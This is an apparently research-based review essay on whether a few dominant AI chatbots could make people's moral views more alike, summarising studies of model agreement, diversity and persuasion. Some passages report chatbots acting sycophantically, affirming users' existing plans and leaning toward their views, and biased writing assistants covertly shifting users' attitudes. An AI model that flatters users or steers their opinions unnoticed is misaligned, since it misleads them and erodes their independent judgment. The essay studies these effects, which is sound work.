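# Moral homogenization through a few widely used AI advisors

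## How advice from the same source could make moral views alike

Moral homogenization is a fall in the variety of moral views across a population, whichever way the average view moves. People now bring personal and moral decisions to AI chatbots, and much of this use is of a few products. ChatGPT alone had an estimated 900 million weekly users (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*). If so many people take moral advice from a few similar sources, their views may grow more alike. It is still unclear whether this is happening, and whether the loss of disagreement would slow moral progress or do little harm.

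One experiment shows how advice from the same source might make moral views more alike, and how it might fail to. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for a real £97 prize and asked them to decide beforehand how much they would keep and how much would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. Before deciding, 144 of the participants discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5. When the researchers gave the chatbot the same decision, it allocated all £97 to the charity in all 20 runs.

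The AI advisor was less consistent in its chats with 144 people, which may have limited how far it drew them toward one answer. It named a figure only about 64% of the time, and those figures averaged £36.70 with a standard deviation of £18.40. It affirmed the person's existing plan in 87% of the conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors with similar instructions, and never openly challenged it. Final donations averaged £25.80 after a chat with the AI, £28.30 after a chat with another person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were not statistically significant, but the evidence that the AI had no effect is also weak.

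For AI advisors to make people's moral views more alike, the advisors must take similar moral positions, their advice must change people's views, and those changes must bring people's views closer together. In the donation experiment, everyone had the same advisor, but the chatbot adapted its advice to each person before it could influence anyone. Its moral default, meaning the moral position or emphasis that a model shows when the user has not asked for a particular one, was to give the whole £97. Audits have reached different conclusions about how similar models' defaults are. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a paper on AI and online advice, cites work that found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. There is firmer evidence that advice changes people's views, at least when researchers instruct a chatbot to argue from a moral principle, as Lyu, Kim and colleagues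 did in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026).

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) make the general case for concern in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article in Trends in Cognitive Sciences. They argue first that models mirror the dominant patterns in their training text, because training favors what is frequent and easy to generalize and smooths over minority views. The resulting outlook is close to that of societies psychologists call WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic), which supply much of the text. Second, people use the same few models for many tasks, from writing to problem-solving to weighing up a point of view. They concede that schools and books can also spread uniformity, but argue that a reader has to absorb and adapt a book's way of reasoning, whereas a chatbot supplies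 the finished reasoning. They also describe a feedback loop in which people take up the models' phrasing and ideas, and the text they then write is used to train the next models.

Most of the evidence in the article concerns writing style, essays and idea generation, so applying it to moral views is partly extrapolation. The article also acknowledges that too much diversity makes coordination and communication harder. Its concern is the loss of what John Stuart Mill thought necessary for knowing any subject, "hearing what can be said about it by persons of every variety of opinion". The donation experiment complicates the argument that using the same model makes people's views alike, because the model gave different people different advice.

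### What could become alike

"Moral views" covers several things that can change independently. One is a verdict, a judgment that an act is right, wrong or permissible. For example, someone running late for work who finds the household's shared water filter empty might conclude that it would be wrong to leave it for the housemates to fill.

Moral framing is the set of words, values and considerations people use to describe a moral question and justify their judgment. Sourati and his coauthors cite an analysis of US Senate speeches on abortion, in which Democrats talked more about fairness and rights and Republicans more about purity and sexual morality.

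Value priorities are the weight a person gives each value relative to the others. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) use the example of someone offered a better-paid job in another city whose partner prefers their current city. Two people may both care about career and partner but rank them differently. Because priorities are relative, researchers who measure them by questionnaire subtract each person's average rating from that person's ratings. A respondent who marks every value 5 out of 6 therefore has the same priorities as one who marks every value 3.

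A population can converge in its moral wording, its verdicts or its reasons and stay divided on the others. Suppose senators of both parties drafted their abortion speeches with the same assistant and all came to speak of rights, some meaning the woman's and others the unborn child's. Their framing would have converged, but their votes need not change. Or suppose everyone in a house accepted a chatbot's verdict that the filter should be filled, one housemate out of loyalty and another to avoid a quarrel. They would divide again over a dilemma that set loyalty against peace and quiet. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisors, uses dilemmas between two values that each clearly favor a different option, so that people can agree on the decision without agreeing on the reasons. A study that counts only verdicts can therefore miss a narrowing of reasons, and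 a study of wording alone can report a narrowing of moral opinion that has not happened.

### A small model of pull

The following arithmetic is an illustration and not an estimate of any real effect. Put a person's view on a numerical scale, such as the number of pounds they think they should give, and call it x. An advisor recommends a. The person moves some share w of the distance to the advice and ends at

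x + w(a − x).

The pull, w, is how far a person moves toward the advice, as a share of the distance between it and their original view. If two people get the same advice with the same pull, the gap between their views shrinks to (1 − w) times its former size. This shrinking is called convergence. It happens for every pair in the population, so dispersion (how spread out the views are, measured for example by the standard deviation) shrinks by the same factor. With w = 0.2, dispersion falls by 20%. The advice's position on the scale affects the average view but not how much the spread shrinks.

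Real chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning that they lean toward the view the user already holds. If a chatbot moves a share s of the way from its own position a to the user's view x, the user hears a + s(x − a) instead of a. Substituting this into the first formula gives x + w(1 − s)(a − x), so dispersion is multiplied by 1 − w(1 − s). Dispersion falls by the full 20% at s = 0, by 10% at s = 0.5, and not at all at s = 1, where the chatbot repeats each person's own view.

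The table illustrates this with two people in the donation task, one inclined to give £10 and the other £60, using a default of £97 and w = 0.2. The last row shows a different kind of change, in which both give £10 more.

| Case | Advice heard | Views afterwards | Gap (£50 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sycophancy, s = 0 | £97 and £97 | £27.40 and £67.40 | £40 |
| Half sycophantic, s = 0.5 | £53.50 and £78.50 | £18.70 and £63.70 | £45 |
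| Fully sycophantic, s = 1 | £10 and £60 | £10 and £60 | £50 |
| Common shift of £10 | not applicable | £20 and £70 | £50 |

The donation experiment suggests how large s can be. If participants started near their average final donation of £25.80, an advisor that didn't adjust to them would have recommended about £71 more than that. The figures the chatbot named averaged about £11 more. That puts s near 0.85, and with w = 0.2 dispersion would fall by only about 3%. The calculation is crude because it uses only the chats in which the chatbot named a figure, but it shows that the advice users receive can be much weaker than the chatbot's default.

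A chatbot that always agreed with its users would leave their opinions as varied as before, but it would still do harm. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models people who reason correctly but mistake a chatbot's agreeable answers for independent evidence. In the model, each person grows more confident, but their beliefs collectively get no closer to the truth. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), which examines how users and chatbots shift each other's opinions, raises the possibility of an echo chamber around each user. People would still disagree, but their disagreements might harden, and more confident people may learn less from those with other views.

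### Common shift

A common shift moves everyone in the same direction and can leave the distances between their views unchanged. If every participant gave £10 more to a charity, the average donation would rise by £10 and the standard deviation would stay the same. That could matter a great deal to the charity, but it is not homogenization. Most experiments report averages, so the distinction is easy to miss. Rahman and colleagues looked for both effects after people had discussed a dilemma with one of three chatbots, and found a common shift but no detectable convergence.

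Pull also varies from person to person, which can make people's views diverge. In a pension-choice experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), the average participant moved 0.41 of the way to the AI's recommendation, but 77 people did not move at all, and the rest moved 0.51 of the way on average. If two people in the donation task both mean to give £20 and a chatbot advises both to give £97, one who moves 0.4 of the way will give £50.80, while one who ignores the advice will still give £20. When the advice is far from what most people think, the first effect may be a new division between those who follow it and those who do not.

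### What happens after the advice ends

Opinions may drift back once the advice stops. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured had mostly disappeared by the next task in the same session. Effects lasted longer when the chatbots were instructed to persuade. Lyu and colleagues still found them two weeks later, though they had partly faded in one of the study's two groups. Teng and colleagues found no fading after 14 to 16 days, but only 47 people returned for that follow-up.

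Drift matters most when people keep coming back for advice. With a pull of 0.2, no sycophancy and no drift, ten consultations on the same question would leave about 11% of the original dispersion. If half of each person's total movement away from their starting view instead fades between consultations, dispersion eventually settles at about a third below its original level just after each consultation and about a sixth below it just before the next. A researcher who surveyed people right after a consultation would then find twice the effect of one who waited until just before the next.

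Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) prove in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* that differences in writing style vanish exponentially fast when every writer adapts to one fixed target. When writers also hold on to a preferred style, some diversity persists, but less of it as the pressure to conform rises. Language models that adapt to each writer can also preserve diversity. Applying these results to morals assumes that people have something like a default moral position to which they return.

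That home position might itself move, and then the drift would stop protecting variety. The result could be lock-in, where a set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines one route to it, in which models learn beliefs from users and repeat them back with added authority. *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (2025) uses a simpler model of opinion, in which an AI reports the average of everyone's opinions. If everyone consults it and nobody has independent access to the truth, all opinions converge on a single value. Moral questions may be close to that case, since there is no agreed way to look up the answer, although people can still draw on experience, argument and each other.

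### Alike compared with what

Any claim that models or people are too similar needs a baseline for how similar they would be without the claimed effect, and the result can depend heavily on which baseline is used. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined a well-known claim that language models give nearly the same answers to open-ended requests. The original work had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. As their baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of them passed the original threshold for convergence. The original pairs passed two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026)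 finds that estimates of excess agreement between models can virtually disappear depending on the analyst's choices.

For people, the natural baseline is a similar group that did not take the advice, measured at the same time. Two people may both condemn cruelty without a chatbot having influenced either of them. Without a comparison group, a narrower range of moral views among chatbot users could equally reflect a news event, a change in the law or the kind of person who starts using chatbots.

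## How similar the moral judgments of leading models are

People who consult different chatbots will hear similar moral advice only if the models behind them reach similar judgments. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 short scenarios to five models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Fifteen scenarios were trolley problems and similar cases, in which someone can save several people but another person will die as a result. Another 25 covered the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (purity and the avoidance of degradation). Ten dilemmas appeared in two wordings each, and ten more appeared in three versions that changed details such as a person's age, race or occupation. The last ten scenarios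 were current policy disputes. The repeats leave about 70 separate dilemmas.

Each model had to classify an act as permissible or not. It did this three times with extended reasoning off and three times with it on, and Madur took the majority verdict in each mode. To summarize how far the five models agreed, he used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

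alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 when all raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if the same overall mix of verdicts were assigned at random.

Without extended reasoning, alpha was 0.781 (95% confidence interval 0.696 to 0.864). Madur's counts imply that two of the models, picked at random, disagreed on about 10% of the scenarios, compared with about 44% for random verdicts.

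The models agreed often, but nobody asked people to judge the same scenarios, so it is hard to know whether people would agree less. For a rough comparison, three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), and any two of them agreed on the better action in about two-thirds of cases. Those dilemmas were probably harder than Madur's, which include textbook cases such as diverting a trolley from five workers to one. All five models approved of diverting it. Madur notes that the models' training text almost certainly included the standard answers to such cases. Users who ask about a trolley problem will get the same answer whether or not the models learned it from that text, but agreement on textbook cases is weak evidence that the models would agree on the unfamiliar problems people bring from their own lives.

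### The 21 disputed scenarios

All five models gave the same majority verdict on 79 scenarios, and at least one differed on the other 21. Those 21 include five trolley-type cases, eight from the moral foundations group, three versions of a case about killing an abuser, and one policy dispute. The table gives some examples.

| Scenario | Judged permissible by |
|---|---|
| Pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley | Gemini only |
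| Child versus adults | Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen |
| Animal research | All except Qwen |
| Inheritance tax | All except Claude |
| Consensual cannibalism | All except DeepSeek |
| Flag desecration | Claude, GPT-5.5, Gemini |

Which models agreed with each other varied from case to case. The three American models disagreed with the two Chinese ones on flag desecration and on trade in body parts, but two cases are too few to show a national pattern.

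In most of these 21 disputed scenarios, one model disagreed with the other four. Five models make ten pairs, of which six agree when there is one dissenter and four agree when the split is three to two. On average, 5.4 pairs agreed, which implies about 15 scenarios with one dissenter and 6 with a three-to-two split. Alpha for these scenarios was only 0.08, close to chance, but that figure means little on its own, because any set of scenarios picked for disagreement will score low.

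For moral homogenization, the most interesting agreement is on questions that divide people. Only one of the ten policy disputes, a dilemma about AI safety and the race for more capable systems, is on Madur's list of 21 cases where the models' verdicts differed. If the list is right, all five models gave the same verdict on each of the other nine, which include predictive policing, pandemic triage and encryption backdoors. But his discussion section counts predictive policing, gene editing and autonomous weapons among the contested cases, so the paper is inconsistent.

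Extended reasoning barely changed overall agreement, with alpha rising from 0.781 to 0.789. On the disputed scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Agreement rose on ten of these scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. Some increase would be likely even if reasoning had no effect, because Madur chose these scenarios for their disagreement in one round of answers, and a second round would tend to show less. On four scenarios where the models had been unanimous, one model now dissented. Madur treats the effect as suggestive because it would not remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons he ran.

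Reasoning changed the models' stated justifications more often than their verdicts. Verdicts flipped on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini and on up to 9% for Qwen. Each model also had to name the ethical theory behind its answer, and that label changed on 9% to 19% of scenarios. Gemini labeled about 59% of its answers utilitarian (judging by outcomes), while GPT-5.5 leaned toward deontology (judging by duties and rights). Two chatbots could therefore give users the same verdict with different moral framing. The labels are weak evidence of this, however, because in a rough check of vocabulary, Claude's label matched the theory suggested by its own reasoning in only 6 of the 25 cases where the check could be applied.

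### Ten models judging people by their acts

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, compared ten models from nine providers. They wrote 229 one-line descriptions of people, each based on a single good, bad or neutral act, and repeatedly asked each model which of two people was morally better. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Every act starts at 1,000 points and gains or loses points after each comparison, depending on the result and the other act's rating.

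The researchers then averaged the ratings for each of the five moral foundations. Acts related to sanctity had the lowest average in all ten models. Authority had the highest in eight, and loyalty had the highest in the other two, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Flash. Despite this agreement, the gaps between foundations were small. Across models, authority averaged 1,019, fairness 1,005 and sanctity 972. On the usual Elo scale, authority would win about 57% of comparisons with sanctity and about 52% with fairness.

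The acts include wrongs as well as good deeds, so harsh ratings of sanctity violations would also lower the average for sanctity. A low score therefore doesn't show that the models give sanctity little weight. All ten models rated the same acts, so part of their common ranking may reflect which acts the researchers included for each foundation.

A second part of the study gives better evidence of similarity, because people answered some of the same questions. Zhang and colleagues built 160 profiles of people who had each done two things, and had the models compare those. The ten models' ratings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.939 between pairs. The ratings of Llama-3.1-8B, an older and much smaller model, correlated less well with theirs, at 0.772.

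Twenty-five people then judged ten of the comparisons. Five of these had a clear favorite, such as a person with two extreme virtues against one with two minor virtues, and people chose the models' favorite 91% of the time. The other five set someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong against someone with two minor virtues. People were divided on these and chose the models' favorite only 62% of the time, although all ten models rated the same person higher in each.

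AI advisors could narrow opinion in a case like this, where the models agree and people do not, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Each model's rating combines about 15 choices per profile, which hides any inconsistency, while each participant chose only once. In each of the five cases, most participants also preferred the models' favorite, so a single rating for the whole group would have matched the models perfectly. A fairer test would ask each model the same question many times and count how often it chose each person.

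### Older models and everyday dilemmas

Earlier work found less similarity, although it measured something else. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (first released in December 2024), Seror (2025) asked 39 models five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. He had each model answer them 161 times, choosing from a different restricted set of answers each time, to test whether its choices fitted a stable set of preferences. Only seven models passed at the 5% level.

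Seror then repeatedly mixed together some of the choices of those seven and sorted the models into groups whose combined choices a single set of preferences could explain. He measured the similarity of two models by how often they landed in the same group. Similarity ranged from 24% between GPT-4 and a small Llama model to 48% among three others. He read this as a shared core with real variation around it. The percentages can't be compared with Madur's alpha, so the two studies do not show that models have become more alike since 2024.

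The strongest evidence of disagreement comes from everyday conflicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) compared models on dilemmas from Reddit and found alphas between −0.64 and 0.34, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the research. Even the highest is far below Madur's 0.781, and the negative alphas mean that some models disagreed more than random verdicts would have.

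Part of the gap may come from the number of possible answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's later study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), used posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. A verdict could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. These five options leave more room for disagreement than Madur's two. Similarly, when two people sorted a sample of the models' free-form answers, they agreed on 66% using all five categories, and on 89% when they only had to decide whether the narrator was at fault.

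Verdicts also depend on how the user tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models 2,939 of these posts and altered versions that kept the same underlying conflict. Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models answered the original post again. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Changing the instructions had an even larger effect. Verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time when the researchers changed the order of verdict and explanation or moved the instructions to another part of the prompt.

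Measured agreement between models therefore depends heavily on the cases and on how the researcher asks. The models Madur tested gave both versions of a scenario the same verdict in at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs, but his scenarios were short and left little to interpretation. Real users tell long stories from their own side, so two housemates who describe the same quarrel to the same chatbot may well get different verdicts. This would preserve some disagreement between the housemates, though not necessarily a useful kind.

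### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Most moral conversations with chatbots do not end in a one-word verdict, so similarity in open-ended answers also matters. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that language models give nearly the same answers to open-ended requests. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (Allen School, University of Washington, 2026).

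Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had 25 models answer 100 of them 50 times each. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored the similarity of each pair. Unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Sometimes different models used the same words. For example, two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

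As the last section described, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the study's baseline of answers to unrelated requests with a stricter one, pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief. Such pairs still share a topic, a language and a format, and their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests.

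In the original study, 61% of pairs passed 0.8 even with a setting meant to make the models more varied, well above the 20% to 32% in the new baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the excess is real, but it does not show that models are more alike than people. The new baseline contains only pairs with different ideas, so any group of people answering the same request would also exceed it, because they would sometimes repeat each other's ideas.

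Settling that question would require human answers to the same requests, which neither side has. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but did not use the results because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. Researchers who want a human baseline for moral views may run into the same problem.

The data on both sides of the dispute show that models usually compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them made that comparison, as did 90.2% of 2,150 responses from the original study. Schaeffer and colleagues reject the description of the answers as two clusters, the river and the weaver, because weaving appeared in only 3.3% of those original responses. They also point out that time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and that people have compared time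 to a river since antiquity. The similarity may therefore reflect either a collapse in the variety of the models' ideas or a common human cliché.

The remedy is also in dispute. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that simple changes to the request, such as asking for startling imagery, made the answers more varied by several measures. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Jiang and colleagues as calling for changes to how models are trained. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious, treating training and changes at the time of use as complementary and calling the comparison with unrelated requests "not a matched baseline".

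Jiang and colleagues have shown that models repeat themselves and each other a great deal, and Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that the published scores exaggerate how much. Neither result carries over directly to moral advice, where the verdicts themselves have to be compared. Two replies to someone who asks whether to report a friend's fraud would share nearly all their vocabulary, so an embedding-based measure could score them as nearly identical even if they recommended opposite things.

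### What people would consult otherwise

Chatbots might still offer more variety than whatever they replace, even if they are less varied than they could be. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with a web search. They asked 27 systems about 155 topics, from marriage and nuclear weapons to the Falklands War, and phrased the request for each topic in 200 different ways. They broke the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

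The researchers measured variety with Hill-Shannon diversity, a statistic from ecology. A score of 1,000 means that the claims are as varied as 1,000 different, equally common claims. The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110 on average. GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621, so the search results were at least 18.7% more diverse than any model's claims. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical system scored about 940 if it relied on its training alone and about 1,600 if it could draw on retrieved web pages.

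The university's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reversed the paper's main comparison and described GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google. By the paper's numbers, it is about 15.7% less varied. The release also gives little attention to the more hopeful finding that variety rose with newer releases in every model family except Qwen, with one of the largest jumps in GPT-5. However, larger models were less varied than smaller ones.

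The web search is a high standard for variety, because few people read 40 pages about anything. It could have been higher, since the researchers searched only for the topic's name and their method understates the variety of the results. This standard may also be disappearing, as Wright and colleagues note that search engines are moving toward AI-written answers. They warn that if AI text came to dominate the pages that models retrieve, the benefit of retrieval could vanish.

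The bigger limitation for this subject is that the study counted claims about the world, and a system can make many different claims about marriage without taking more than one moral position on it. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, suggest using the full range of valid answers as a baseline, which requires neither people nor a search engine. They found that leading models often return to a small part of that range. With moral questions, however, people often disagree about which answers are valid.

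For moral advice, the alternative to a chatbot is usually a friend, a relative, a religious leader or an online forum. Any one of these may be narrower than a chatbot, since people tend to ask those who share their outlook. But different people ask different friends, so a population can keep its variety of views even if each person hears only one. Wright and colleagues measured the variety within a single system's output, not the variety between the sources that different people use.

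### Why concentration matters

If everyone used the same chatbot, differences between models would do nothing to preserve variety. Suppose each user accepts the verdict of one model, and the model gives everyone the same verdict. The chance that two randomly chosen users end up with the same verdict is then

H + (1 − H)q,

where H is the chance that they use the same model and q is how often two different models agree. H is the sum of the squared market shares, a standard measure of concentration.

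Madur's results give a q of about 0.90 over all his scenarios and 0.54 over the disputed ones. The market shares below are invented for illustration.

| Market | All 100 scenarios | The 21 disputed scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Five models with 20% each | 92% | 63% |
| One model with 70%, four sharing the rest | 95% | 78% |

The concentration of users on a few models has little effect where the models already agree, but it matters much more on the disputed scenarios, because the verdict a user gets there depends on which model they ask.

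The real value of H is uncertain. ChatGPT has an estimated 900 million weekly users, but that is not a market share, and many people use more than one chatbot. The relevant figure is each model's share of moral conversations, which could differ from its share of all use.

The calculation also overstates how alike the verdicts would be, because it assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same dilemma. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that the answer often changes when people tell the story differently. Two people on opposite sides of a quarrel might each come away from the same chatbot believing the other was at fault.

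## Assistants instructed to favour one moral position

Similar answers from different models can make people's views more alike only if those answers change people's minds. The strongest evidence that an AI assistant can do this comes from experiments in which researchers told it which side to take. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two such experiments, both preregistered, with 2,582 people in total.

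Participants wrote a short essay on a disputed issue in an app that resembled a word processor. As they typed, the app suggested continuations of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing Tab. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", and the app added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

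*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 participants wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favored testing, and others read the model's arguments as a list and then wrote without its help. The second had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. GPT-4 leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic, and the researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks before the experiment.

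In the first experiment, people who wrote with the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. In the second, people given the suggestions moved from their own earlier answers toward the assistant's position, while the control group did not. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect than receiving them while writing. Even the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions shifted their views.

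Interviews with 19 people who had written with a similar tool suggest why the timing matters. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) found that writers often started judging the assistant's suggestions before working out their own ideas, then elaborated on those suggestions. In 1,291 writing sessions, the topics the assistant raised tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control. The autocomplete experiments could not identify the psychological mechanism. Participants may have brought their opinions into line with what they had written, or the assistant's arguments may have come to mind more easily.

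About three-quarters of the participants who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. In the second experiment, neither warning some participants about the bias before they wrote nor telling others immediately afterward reduced the shift.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues write in their abstract that attitudes "converged towards the AI's position". That describes a change in the average, which could come from convergence or a common shift. Suppose writers without help average 3 on the scale and the assistant argues for 5. The average would rise by about half a point if each writer moved a quarter of the way to 5 or if everyone moved up half a point, but only the first change would noticeably reduce dispersion.

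### The original experiment and its spread

The method comes from Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone, another received suggestions from a GPT-3 model set to praise social media, and a third from a model set to criticize it. In a survey afterward, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. Each shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

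If "no" counts as −1, undecided as 0 and "yes" as 1, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.82 among people who wrote alone and 0.81 among those with the favorable assistant. Opinion shifted but its spread barely changed, though a scale with only three answers is poorly suited to detecting a small narrowing.

Jakesch and colleagues also found that people were worse at spotting a bias they shared. When the assistant supported participants' views, 10% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% when it opposed their views.

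### Stricter or more lenient

Teng and colleagues studied moral judgments directly, rather than views on questions that are only partly moral, such as standardized testing and social media. Their 53 participants in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a poorly performing relative and a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again.

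For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the person's rating. Its instructions described it as a neutral coach but told it to argue for leniency if the person had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if below 5. For the other four acts, a second chatbot discussed neutral subjects, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

| Acts | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
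| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and stayed there. The average after neutral chats did not change significantly, but these chats were about pets, which makes them a limited control. They cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about the act for five minutes. Some of the later change may also have happened without the chatbot. Two weeks later, ratings had fallen for acts that people had rated above 5 and not discussed, as extreme ratings usually do when people rate again. The effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved was weak and inconsistent.

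Among the 26 people who had acts of both kinds, the gap between the high-rated and low-rated acts shrank from 4.3 points to 2.7, and then to 2.3 at the follow-up. The researchers built this narrowing into the design by having the chatbot always argue toward the middle of the scale. The gap also compares two sets of acts, so it does not show whether different people came to agree about the same act. Standard deviations rose within both groups of acts, but this is also weak evidence about agreement, because the researchers had grouped the acts by their starting ratings, which forced the ratings in each group to start close together.

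### Duties or consequences

Lyu and colleagues' experiments allow a better comparison of dispersion. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that argued from duties, such as never deliberately harming an innocent person, and one that argued from consequences. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all the dilemmas alone again.

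In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm. In the other half, a similar act would do too little good to justify it, so both approaches should reject it. The researchers used a standard method to turn these judgments into two scores for each person. If C is the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the second kind of dilemma and I is the share rejected in the first kind, then

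utilitarian score U = C − I

deontological score D = I ÷ (1 − U).

A person who rejects every harmful act has a U of 0 and a D of 1. The published scores appear to be rescaled to average zero over the whole study, which is why some are negative. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Chatbot argued from | Score | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
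| Duties | Deontological | −0.23 (0.87) | 0.60 (0.84) | 0.37 (0.94) |
| Duties | Utilitarian | −0.18 (0.75) | −0.34 (0.97) | −0.33 (1.04) |
| Consequences | Deontological | −0.25 (0.77) | −0.30 (1.14) | −0.15 (1.05) |
| Consequences | Utilitarian | −0.24 (0.78) | 0.60 (0.95) | 0.44 (1.05) |

Each chatbot raised the score it argued for by more than 0.8, or about one standard deviation. The standard deviations all rose except that of deontological scores right after the chats with the duties chatbot, which fell from 0.87 to 0.84 but was 0.94 two weeks later. The study is good evidence that a chatbot can move people's moral leanings, but it does not support the idea that people who talk to the same chatbot end up closer together. The result looks more like a common shift, with some people moving further than others.

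The figures do not rule out convergence. With about 60 people per chatbot, each standard deviation has a standard error of about 9%, so a narrowing of a few percent would not be detectable. The scoring method may also hide some convergence. D is calculated by dividing by 1 − U, which shrinks as people become more utilitarian, so minor differences in answers become large differences in D. That could explain why deontological scores spread out so much among people who talked to the consequences chatbot.

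The table implies that the standard deviation across both groups combined rose from 0.82 to 1.10 for deontological scores and from 0.77 to 1.07 for utilitarian ones. Part of the increase comes from the groups moving apart. Roughly the same thing would happen in a population that split its questions between two assistants with opposite moral defaults.

This first study had no control group, but the two chatbots moved people in different directions, so simply discussing the dilemmas cannot explain the results. The second study, with 274 Americans, included a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with that group, people who had talked to the duties chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology, and those who had talked to the consequences chatbot scored 0.67 higher on utilitarianism. The spread of scores does not appear to have narrowed. For deontology it was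 0.82 with the duties chatbot and 0.81 in the control group, and for utilitarianism it was 1.04 with the consequences chatbot and 0.77 in the control group.

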